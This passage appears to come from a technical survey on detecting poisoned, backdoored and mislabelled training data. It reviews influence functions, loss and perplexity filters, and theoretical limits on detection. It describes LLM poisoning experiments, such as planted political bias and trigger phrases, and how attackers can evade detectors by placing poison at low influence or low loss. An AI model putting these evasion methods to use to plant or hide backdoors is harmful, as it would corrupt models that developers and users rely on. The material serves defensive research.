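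### Searching for wrong labels

Self-influence has worked best for finding wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the "spam" or "not spam" label on 10% of 4,147 emails, then simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of self-influence. This reviewer found the flipped labels sooner than one who checked in order of loss or at random.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10. They mislabelled 10% of the training images, giving each the wrong label that a network trained on correct data had rated most likely. The top 20% of TracIn's self-influence ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, because the full Hessian required too much computation. With TracIn's ranking, a reviewer would check 10,000 images to find a little over 4,000 errors. That is a good use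 of a reviewer's time, but deleting all 10,000 would discard nearly 6,000 correctly labelled images.

Zhu and Cangelosi's review of the field, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), includes a similar experiment. They changed 10% of the labels at random, retrained the model and counted how many changed labels appeared in the top 10% to 50% of the self-influence ranking. They concluded that the method could help find wrong labels in large datasets. They then ranked MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with its original labels, and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including two 3s that looked more like 8s.

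An ambiguous example can still be correctly labeled, and a model that will have to read bad handwriting may need to train on a badly written 3. The ranking is useful for choosing which examples a person should review, but using it to delete examples automatically is much less safe.

### The fragility criticism

The most serious objection to influence functions is that they may not estimate influence in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the scores with the actual effect of deleting training examples and retraining. On MNIST, with a test image that the model predicted badly, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

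The rank correlation also depended on choices unrelated to the training data. In one very small network, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common technique that discourages large parameters. In another network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

As Basu and colleagues acknowledged, however, retraining is a poor benchmark for a large model. When they trained their ImageNet model for two more passes over all the data, without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes like this can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues went back over the earlier experiments to look for the cause of the fragility, which remained unclear.

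Part of the answer may be that influence functions estimate something slightly different from the effect of retraining without an example. Koh and colleagues recount that Bae and others showed in 2022 that the scores match the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions on the remaining data roughly steady. Someone screening data for corrupted examples could reasonably accept this measure.

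Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups of examples instead of single ones, and Zhu and Cangelosi's review includes a test of this kind. For each of four image datasets, they trained models on 100 random halves of the data and used influence scores to predict which halves would produce models with a higher output on a test image. The rank correlation between prediction and result was between 0.43 and 0.50, even for large modern networks. The predictions were much better than chance but far from perfect. This supports using influence to rank examples for review, but a single example's score is weak evidence that the example is corrupted.

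### Scores that change from run to run

The order of the data and the starting parameters vary randomly between training runs, and an example's influence can vary with them. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

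Their alternative, f-INE, defines influence through a statistical test. An example is influential if an observer could tell, despite the randomness of training, whether it had been included. At many points during training, f-INE compares the gradient on the test data with the average gradient of a random batch, once with the suspect example in the batch and once without. This gives two sets of numbers, and the score measures how easily a threshold can separate them. f-INE is still an approximation, because it never trains a model without the example, but it uses the full distribution of the numbers, whereas TracIn uses only a sum.

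Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on poisoned fine-tuning data. They started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with good answers, and added 50 instructions whose answers were biased against Joe Biden. They did the same for abortion. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the language model Llama-3.1-8B gave 40% more negative responses about Biden and 60% more about abortion. The researchers then scored every training example by its influence on ten test questions about the subject.

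For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, and 20% expected from a random ranking. One poisoned answer was a short story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical tone. LESS gave it a score near zero, but f-INE ranked it in the top 10% because the story's gradient matched the test gradient very strongly at a few checkpoints and hardly at all at the others. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's across three training runs.

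These are real improvements, but the list would still be hard to use, because the top 20% is about 210 instructions, of which only 30 or so would be poisoned. On ordinary wrong labels, with 20% of MNIST mislabelled, f-INE did almost exactly as well as TracIn. The poisoning test also gave the defender a lot of help, because the ten questions were about Biden, the subject of the poison, and a defender who didn't suspect bias against him would have no reason to write them.

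### A defence for summarization models

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built a defence that requires less knowledge of the attack. It protects models fine-tuned to summarize documents. Each poisoned training pair combines an ordinary document with a bad summary, which might reverse the document's sentiment, contain toxic language, change a fact or introduce a social bias. The attack uses no trigger, so the model misbehaves on ordinary documents.

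The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and then uses DataInf to score every training pair against 1,000 clean documents. The 20% of pairs with the largest scores in absolute value become candidates. The defender then runs four automatic checks, one for each type of attack, to determine which candidates to flag. One check uses a classifier to compare the sentiment of the summary with that of the document.

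Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six datasets, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Depending on the model and the attack, the top 20% contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned pairs, so roughly 40% of the candidates were poisoned, compared with 10% of all pairs. After the checks, 86% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned.

The paper also reports the defence's recall, the share of poisoned pairs it catches, as 84% to 94%. This cannot be a share of all the poisoned pairs, because the defence checks only the top 20%, which leaves out 14% to 29% of them. If it is a share of the poisoned pairs in the top 20%, the whole defence catches about 60% to 80%.

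This defence uses influence to narrow the search, then relies heavily on the checks to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Against a fifth kind of attack that none of the checks covers, the defender would be left with a list in which more than half the examples are clean. An attacker who knows about the defence can also plant examples with lower influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, their reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

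One proposal is for a defender with no clean documents to build a reference set from the training pairs that have low influence. This is circular, since the defender needs a reference set to compute these influence scores. Self-influence could provide a first ranking, but poisoned pairs that mask each other would have a good chance of getting into the reference set.

### Influence in pretraining data

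Pretraining data is a harder test than fine-tuning sets, which are small. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most increased its tendency to produce toxic language. Deleting the top 10% and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the data reduced it by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

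One reason was that the highest-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words, which help predict any text, toxic or not. Coalson and colleagues had more success when they subtracted each document's influence on harmless text, scored individual tokens instead of documents, and trained the model to avoid the tokens they found. This lowered toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end GPU, and using the smaller model with some other optimizations reduced this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, one GPU would take about 81 days to score the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set.

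Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the more basic question of whether "influential" examples have anything to do with the behaviour at issue. They used models similar to GPT-2, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a point of grammar, removed every sentence they could find that had it, and trained one model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the grammar, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence score should identify them.

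To isolate the grammar, they measured each training sentence's influence on a correct sentence and subtracted its influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property:

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
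| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% |

For "himself" and "herself", a simple keyword search scored 100%. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three influence methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared. The weakest, like TracIn, leaves out the Hessian, so including the Hessian seems to help, though it takes a lot of computation.

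Most of the sentences without the property still had some connection to it. Some had related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, the model trained on Wikipedia often relied on sentences that mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. These made up 66% of the top ten, and sentences that mentioned both halves made up 19%. Such models may really learn facts this way, in which case the scores are right, but this makes screening harder. Someone who tried to trace a planted preference for Citroen over Renault might get a list of uncorrupted pages about Citroen.

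The study used small models and trained each one only once, and influence functions may pick out more abstract similarities in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues also knew both the correct and the incorrect sentence, an advantage that a defender lacks. Without the incorrect one, the rankings for "himself" and "anymore" got worse.

The fragility criticism therefore still applies. Influence scores can rank mislabelled examples and some kinds of poisoned examples highly, but they cannot reliably show that a particular example caused a particular behaviour.

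The choice of test example determines which training examples an influence score marks as normal. With self-influence, an example looks normal if the model would predict it from the rest of the training data, which is also suspect. Poisoned examples can pass this test by supporting each other, and rare but correct examples can fail it. With a trusted reference set, an example looks normal if it improves the model's performance on that set or barely changes it. Poisoned examples can pass this test if they affect only inputs missing from the set, such as those with a trigger. Both methods require a gradient for every example, and often an approximate Hessian, whereas training already produces each example's loss.

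## Loss during training as a sign of mislabelled and backdoored examples

A trainer could rank examples by loss and remove the suspicious ones, but whether a high or low loss is suspicious depends on the type of corruption. Early in training, a mislabelled example tends to keep a high loss, while an example with a simple backdoor trigger tends to reach a low one, often sooner than clean examples do. A filter that removes examples from only one end of the ranking is therefore likely to miss one of the two types.

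### Co-teaching

A large network can eventually memorise every wrong label in its training set, but it usually first learns patterns that many examples share, such as what most cats look like. It learns these in the early *epochs* (passes over the training data) and fits the exceptions later. So for part of training, a low loss is good evidence that a label is right.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method on this. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. For each batch:

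1. each network computes its loss on every example;
2. each network selects the share *R* of the batch on which its loss is lowest;
3. each network updates its parameters using only the examples that the *other* network selected.

The share *R* starts near 100% and shrinks. In epoch *T* it is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share of labels that are wrong. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the networks train on 95.5% of each batch in the first epoch and on 55% from the tenth epoch onwards. They can safely use nearly everything at the start, before they have begun to memorise.

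The exchange matters because a network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it selects a picture of a cat labelled "dog". Training on it lowers the picture's loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again. A second network with a different starting point makes somewhat different mistakes, so it may well leave the picture out.

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on clean test images. They compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and with MentorNet, an earlier method that also selects small-loss examples but has no second network to exchange them with:

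| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all moved to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The last row is the hardest case because the mislabelled examples in each class all have the same wrong label and are nearly as common as the correctly labelled ones. Co-teaching helped less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 45% of each class's labels changed to one other class, it raised accuracy only from 32.0% to 34.8%.

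In these tests, the method used the true share of wrong labels. A trainer would normally have to estimate that share, and accuracy depends heavily on the estimate. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels, dropping 45% of each batch gave 87.6% accuracy, dropping about 56% gave 97.9%, and dropping about 68% gave 69.5%. Dropping 56% removed a fair number of correctly labelled digits, but this did no harm because MNIST has thousands of similar ones.

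Small-loss selection could make things worse on a dataset with a backdoor. If the network has already learned the trigger, the poisoned examples have some of the lowest losses in the batch, so the method will select them ahead of clean examples.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used low loss as a sign that an example was backdoored. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images during the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs.

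The reason is that a trigger, a single pattern that always comes with the same label, is much easier to learn than a varied class such as birds. Li and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster for stronger attacks and at higher poisoning rates. They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn produces a weak backdoor or requires many more poisoned examples.

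Li and colleagues found that deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs and retraining did not work well, although *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later described this as an easy way to remove backdoor examples. Loss on poisoned images falls quickly on average, but some of them keep a high loss. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the filter must catch most of them. If the trainer waits longer, many clean images have low losses too. With a simple patch as the trigger, only 26% of the 500 lowest-loss images after 20 epochs were poisoned.

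Li and colleagues therefore changed the training to preserve the gap. For the first 20 epochs, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the training program raises it instead of lowering it. The losses on clean examples stay around 0.5, while those on poisoned examples fall so quickly that they drop below that level anyway. With this change, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned.

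Those 500 images are 1% of the dataset, and 4,500 poisoned images remain. Deleting the 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses them to *unlearn* the backdoor instead. The network trains normally on the full dataset for another 60 epochs and then spends 20 epochs minimising

(average loss on the rest) − (average loss on the isolated 1%)

The minus sign means that training now makes the network worse at predicting the attacker's label for the isolated images. Those images share the trigger, so the easiest way for the network to stop predicting that label is to stop using the trigger. This also disables the backdoor that the other 4,500 images support, because they rely on the same link between the trigger and one class.

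| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6%, 84.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8%, 95.3% |
| Part of ImageNet | 4 | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5%, 86.9% |

These are averages for datasets with 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, the simple patch's success rate fell from 100% to 3%, while an attack that blends features of existing images still worked 30% of the time. The method also worked when Li and colleagues changed the amount of poison but still isolated 1% of the data. After the defence, the patch succeeded 3% of the time with 1% poison and 5% of the time with 50% poison. At 70% poison, the method failed against two of the four attacks they tried.

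Someone training a model usually does not know whether the data contains a backdoor, and so may use the method on clean data. On clean CIFAR-10, where the isolated 1% contains only good images, the method lowered accuracy only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

The weak point is the assumption that networks learn triggers quickly. Li and colleagues accepted that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but knew of no way to do it without controlling the training. In later attacks by Qi and colleagues, some triggered images keep their correct labels, so the trigger predicts the label less reliably. This would probably slow the fall in loss too.

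*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that networks learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. Its detector, BaDLoss, therefore records each example's loss over several epochs and compares the whole curve with those of a small set of clean examples. It can flag an example whose loss falls too fast or too slowly, which deals with the conflict between the two filters. However, it again needs a reference set, and the trainer still has to choose how many examples to reject.

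### Removing high-loss examples from instruction data

Filtering out high-loss examples is harder with language models, because a poisoned text can resemble both a mislabelled example and a backdoored one. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with around 500 examples from each. They added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and labelled them as positive. After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond from tasks it had not trained on.

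The "James Bond" examples started with high losses even though they contained a trigger, because their labels were wrong and Wan and colleagues had picked texts that a similar model rated as very negative. Most of the poison's effect appeared between the third and sixth epochs, well after the model had become good at its ordinary task.

To test the filter, they trained for two epochs, then removed the examples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the training data eliminated half of the poisoned examples. When they retrained the model on the rest, it misclassified 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3%.

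The result depended heavily on when they measured the loss. Taking the training set as 5,000 examples, the cost of catching 50 poisoned ones was roughly:

| Loss measured | Data removed to catch half the poison | Clean examples lost per poisoned one caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% | 21 |
| After two epochs | 6.3% | 5 |
| After six epochs | 53.2% | 52 |

Before fine-tuning, the model also has high loss on many clean examples. After six epochs it has learned the poisoned examples, and the filter does slightly worse than removing examples at random. A trainer who doesn't know what the poison looks like has no obvious way to tell that two epochs is the right time to filter.

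Stopping training at that point is itself a defence. After two epochs the attack worked on 21.4% of the texts, a lower rate than with filtering and retraining, but accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

### Later tests of the same filter

Filtering by loss has worked less well against more recent attacks. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught it to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half at random would. The paper's explanation is that an aligned model has already been trained to refuse, so refusals are not hard for it to learn. That is plausible, but the test used a model that had trained for six epochs, by which time the filter had stopped working in Wan and colleagues' experiments too. Measuring loss after two epochs would have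 been a fairer comparison.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, did measure after two epochs, and the filter failed more completely. Their attack hides a backdoor in training data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. They tested it on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and responding to harmless requests that sound risky. In the tweet data, tweets about AI were always labelled "negative". Between 2% and 10% of the examples were poisoned.

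They scored the filter by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.029 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 on the other two tasks, so almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than almost every clean one. A trainer who removed the examples with the highest losses would have kept nearly all of the poisoned ones and raised their share of the dataset.

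Wu and colleagues point out that a score this far below 0.5 is informative, and that filtering out low-loss examples instead may help. In their data, ranking by low loss would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. But they compared equal numbers of each, in a single training run, and they knew which examples were poisoned. A trainer who doesn't know this has to decide which end of the ranking to remove.

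Wan and colleagues ran the same kind of filter after the same number of epochs and found the poison at the top of the loss ranking. One likely reason is that Wan and colleagues had selected texts that were hard to fit to the attacker's label with a similar model, while Wu and colleagues had not. If so, the attacker can choose which end of the ranking the poison is on. Filtering both ends might catch both attacks, but it would remove more clean data and do little against the refusals in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which were spread through the ranking.

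Catching half of the poisoned documents may not be enough, because the number left in the data matters more than their share of it. Souly and colleagues found that this pattern was more consistent in larger models.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity filter is a high-loss filter. It usually takes its scores from a separate, already trained model, so a developer can screen a text before using it. This catches clumsy attacks, but like other high-loss filters, it can miss poison that is more predictable than the clean data, as Poison Fountain's text already was.

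Wu and colleagues scored their inputs with GPT-2, an early language model. The poisoned tweets had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones. A filter set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean inputs caught 2.8% of the poison in the multiple-choice questions and none in the other two tasks. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for biased answers, which had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary answers. This is unsurprising, since language models wrote the biased answers and can easily predict that kind of prose.

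*Winter Soldier* suggests a perplexity filter as a defence against its own poison, which had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model. That figure is not obviously high, and it is hard to interpret without the perplexity of clean text under the same model.

ONION, another kind of perplexity defence, deletes individual words that make a text less predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. When the triggers were inserted words or sentences, attack success rates after the defence ranged from 1% to 97%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack still succeeded between 93% and 99% of the time, because there was no odd word to delete. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean questions, in one case from 39% to 26%.

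Zhao and colleagues' own method uses the gradient at the model's output layer instead of the loss. It measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over directions, and flags the examples with the most even spread. The method found all the poison and brought attack success to zero in all 16 tests, but the figures for one dataset imply that nearly half of the flagged examples were clean. The poison in every test also trained the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link, so a search for repeated sentences might have worked just as well.

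### Rare examples and data seen once

Rare but correct examples, such as photographs of an unusual breed of cat, can have the same loss history as mislabelled ones. Small-loss selection leaves them out of the updates, so their loss stays high and it leaves them out again. These may be the most important examples to keep, since nothing else in the dataset covers the same cases. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so the overall accuracy figures for Co-teaching would hardly reflect this loss of coverage.

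A low-loss filter keeps rare examples and removes easy ones, which in text include standard definitions, common phrases and well-formatted code. Losing some of these matters less when there are many near-copies, but Li and colleagues warn that a trainer could discard a lot of valuable data from a dataset that was already clean.

Another difficulty is that a language model may train on most of its pretraining documents only once. Each of those documents then has a single loss, measured before the model has trained on it, rather than a loss curve. Co-teaching, Anti-Backdoor Learning and BaDLoss all use networks that train on each example many times.

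That single loss also depends on when the model sees the document during training. Near the start, almost every document has a high loss. The first poisoned documents may have high losses because the trigger is new to the model, and later ones low losses because it has already learned the pattern. Comparing documents within the same batch, as Co-teaching does, removes the effect of the model's overall progress, but a batch of mixed web text contains poems, price lists and code, whose losses differ widely even when none of them are corrupted.

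The trainer could instead score the whole corpus with the finished model. This takes roughly a third of the computation used in training, and by then the model may have learned the poison. Scoring with a model that has never seen the data avoids that risk. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested scoring before fine-tuning. In a dataset where 2% of the examples were poisoned, their method removed about 21 clean examples for each poisoned one it caught.

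Some poisoned documents would keep a high loss however long training lasted. Those in Souly and colleagues' study contain several hundred random tokens, which no model can learn to predict. But the web is also full of serial numbers, encryption keys and broken pages that no model can predict, so high loss wouldn't single out the poison. Isolating a fixed percentage of examples, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, would work no better at this scale. One per cent of 260 million documents is 2.6 million, of which at most 250 would be poisoned, so the unlearning step would train the model to get millions of good documents wrong.

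Loss filters judge whether an example is normal by how quickly a network learns to predict it. Co-teaching treats an example as normal if the network soon gets it right with help from the rest of the data, while Anti-Backdoor Learning treats it as normal if it takes a while to learn. Both base this standard on the suspect dataset and the trainer's guess at how much to remove. A perplexity filter bases it on another model's training text. An attacker can defeat these filters with poison that the model learns at an ordinary speed, or with poison that falls at the end of the ranking that the trainer trusts.

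## The hat experiment and why every detector needs an assumption

Attackers have found ways around detectors based on representations, influence and loss. Khaddaj et al. argue that a better detector can't end this contest, because a planted pattern need not differ in any way from a natural one. A detector therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker who learns what it assumes can try to violate that assumption.

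### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Hats already appear in a small number of ImageNet's photographs. Khaddaj et al. pasted generated pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs. Networks trained on this data learned to treat a hat as evidence of a cat, so adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted their predictions towards "cat". Every training image altered to create this trigger still showed a cat and had the label "cat", so a reviewer looking for wrong labels would find none. The images were only somewhat realistic, but an attacker with a good image generator could make them more realistic.

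Other triggers work without any tampering with the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else is enough to make a classifier label it "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a picture makes a network more likely to classify it as "deer".

Natural triggers like these are common. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched 54 ordinary image and text models from trusted sources and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer for 94% of 50,000 test images to a class the researchers had chosen. In a model that rates film reviews, the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90% of positive reviews to negative. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what it does, so their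 definition covers these triggers even though nobody planted them.

### Does the general claim follow?

Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of cats in hats. An attacker may have planted them, or they may come from someone who likes dressing up cats, and the files could be identical either way. If they are, a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine which examples are backdoored. A detector also needs information about where the photographs came from, or an assumption about which origin is more likely.

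This reasoning is sound, but it covers only poison that could have arisen naturally. The hats show only that some backdoors look natural. Tran and colleagues planted hundreds of aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 with the same small mark and the same wrong label, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in real photographs. A detector that flags those images still assumes that real photographs don't share such marks, but that assumption is very safe. Every detector needs an assumption, but some assumptions are much harder for an attacker to break than others.

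Tao and colleagues also found that defences against planted backdoors worked less well on natural ones, which is a reason for caution about the general claim. If the two kinds were always alike, the defences should have done about equally well on both. So the backdoors that researchers usually plant seem to differ from natural ones, although an attacker who chooses hats can remove much of the difference.

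Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their defender receives a dataset that has an even chance of containing poison and must say whether it does. The defender knows the exact probability of every possible clean example, which is far more than any reference set could provide. The researchers showed that if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector still has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss.

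When the number of possible examples is finite, detection can work, but only if the dataset is large enough. The required size grows with the square root of that number. For a 10% error rate, Pichler and colleagues calculated that a universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images of the kind in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. Of the datasets they considered, the required size was attainable only for very small tables of data, such as a famous set of flower measurements.

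A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that all possible images are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker secretly picks one in every thousand possible images and plants only those. Any planted image could have been a clean one, so the defender can notice something odd only if the same image appears twice, as in the puzzle about how many people it takes before two share a birthday. There are so many possible images that a repeat would almost never happen.

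But planting random images like these would not teach a network any trigger. The theorem requires planted examples to come from a different distribution than clean ones, but not to change the model's behaviour. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example of an attack that works, in which altering half of 150 points in a plane moved the classifier's decision boundary. A detector that examined the data along one direction found nothing unusual, but the attack was built around that direction, and a detector using another one might have caught it.

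The theorem still allows detection if clean data never contains anything like the planted examples, or if the defender knows what kind of attack to expect. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must account for the attacks it will face, and accept that detection can work in specific settings.

### Four families of assumption

Khaddaj et al. sorted existing defences by what they assume, and found a way for each assumption to fail:

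| Assumption | How a defender uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's representations | Look for outliers or clusters | An adaptive attack blends the groups |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the image | Search for changes of that form | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Keep examples that help one another | Poisoned examples with correct labels can help |
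| Features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Train a model that ignores anything rare enough for an attacker to have planted | Good accuracy also depends on rare features |

The last assumption is attractive because it can support a proof. Levine and Feizi split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. One planted example affects only one model, so they can certify that no attack below a certain size will change the result, whatever the trigger looks like. But a model trained on a small part of the data misses many of the rarer cases in the full set, so the method can stay reasonably accurate only when it certifies against small attacks.

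### The cost of deleting rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) worked out mathematically how much accuracy depends on rare examples. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many *subpopulations*. The class "bird", for example, includes different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are very common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a *long tail*.

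In a dataset of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about one in *n* of all cases, it will come up again, and memorising its single example will help. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example is almost useless. The model has only one example in both cases, so it can't distinguish them and has to memorise the useless examples to benefit from the useful ones.

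Feldman proved that a learner pays for each of these single examples that it gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the data. One calculation assumes 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and not fitting these single examples adds about 7 percentage points to that error.

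A trainer who deletes everything unusual would see a similar loss of accuracy. The proof assumes that a learner often can't work out the label of one subpopulation from the others, which is pessimistic because real networks sometimes can. But experiments support its conclusion. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in several image datasets and found a mixture of mislabelled, strange, and correct but atypical images. Deleting them made the trained models significantly less accurate. Training methods designed for privacy, which prevent a model from memorising individual labels, also reduce accuracy. In results that Feldman cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 92.8% to 82.7%. Other work found that such losses are larger for groups with few examples in the data.

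If a mislabelled example belongs to a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. If it is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the data can correct it, and the model's best policy may still be to memorise the label. Filters based on disagreement are therefore much safer where data is plentiful than in the long tail. An attacker who plants a claim about a subject that nothing else in the data covers is exploiting the memorisation of lone examples, which a good learner needs.

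These results don't justify keeping every training example. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj et al. propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They chose it because an attacker can't easily violate this assumption without weakening the backdoor. A *feature* is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears.

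To measure a feature's strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. They then take the models whose subset happened to contain exactly *k* examples with the feature, and test them on other examples that have it. The *output function* g(k) is the average result. The result they use is the margin, which is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

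s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding a photograph of a rare dog breed to the training set quickly improves a model's results on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Another photograph with some sky in it hardly changes the model's results.

A working trigger should be strong because the model has to learn it from the poisoned examples alone. The margin is low with no poisoned examples, g(0), and high with all *p* of them, g(p). If it rises from −5 to 5 over 500 examples, each one adds 0.02 on average, so at some point the rise must be at least that steep.

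Khaddaj et al. checked this on CIFAR-10 by putting a small red square on 1% of the training images and giving them all the same label. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the training subset, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

### Finding the group that supports itself

The defender doesn't know which feature is the trigger, and so can't compute its g(k) directly. The detection algorithm looks for the trigger's examples instead:

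1. For every image, fit a simple formula that predicts its margin by adding up one weight for each training image in the subset. The weights show how much training on one image helps with another.
2. For any group of images, take the average weight that its members receive from one another and subtract the average weight they receive from images outside the group. This estimates the strength of whatever feature the group shares.
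3. Search for groups with the highest strength, starting from random groups and swapping images in and out for as long as the result improves.
4. Score each image by how often it ends up in these groups, delete the images with the highest scores and retrain.

The weights are a form of influence, estimated from thousands of real training runs instead of from gradients. Self-influence can miss poisoned images because they support one another, but this method uses that mutual support to detect them.

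The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Suppose the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, by a gap of more than

2pC · ε^(1/2) · n^(1/4)

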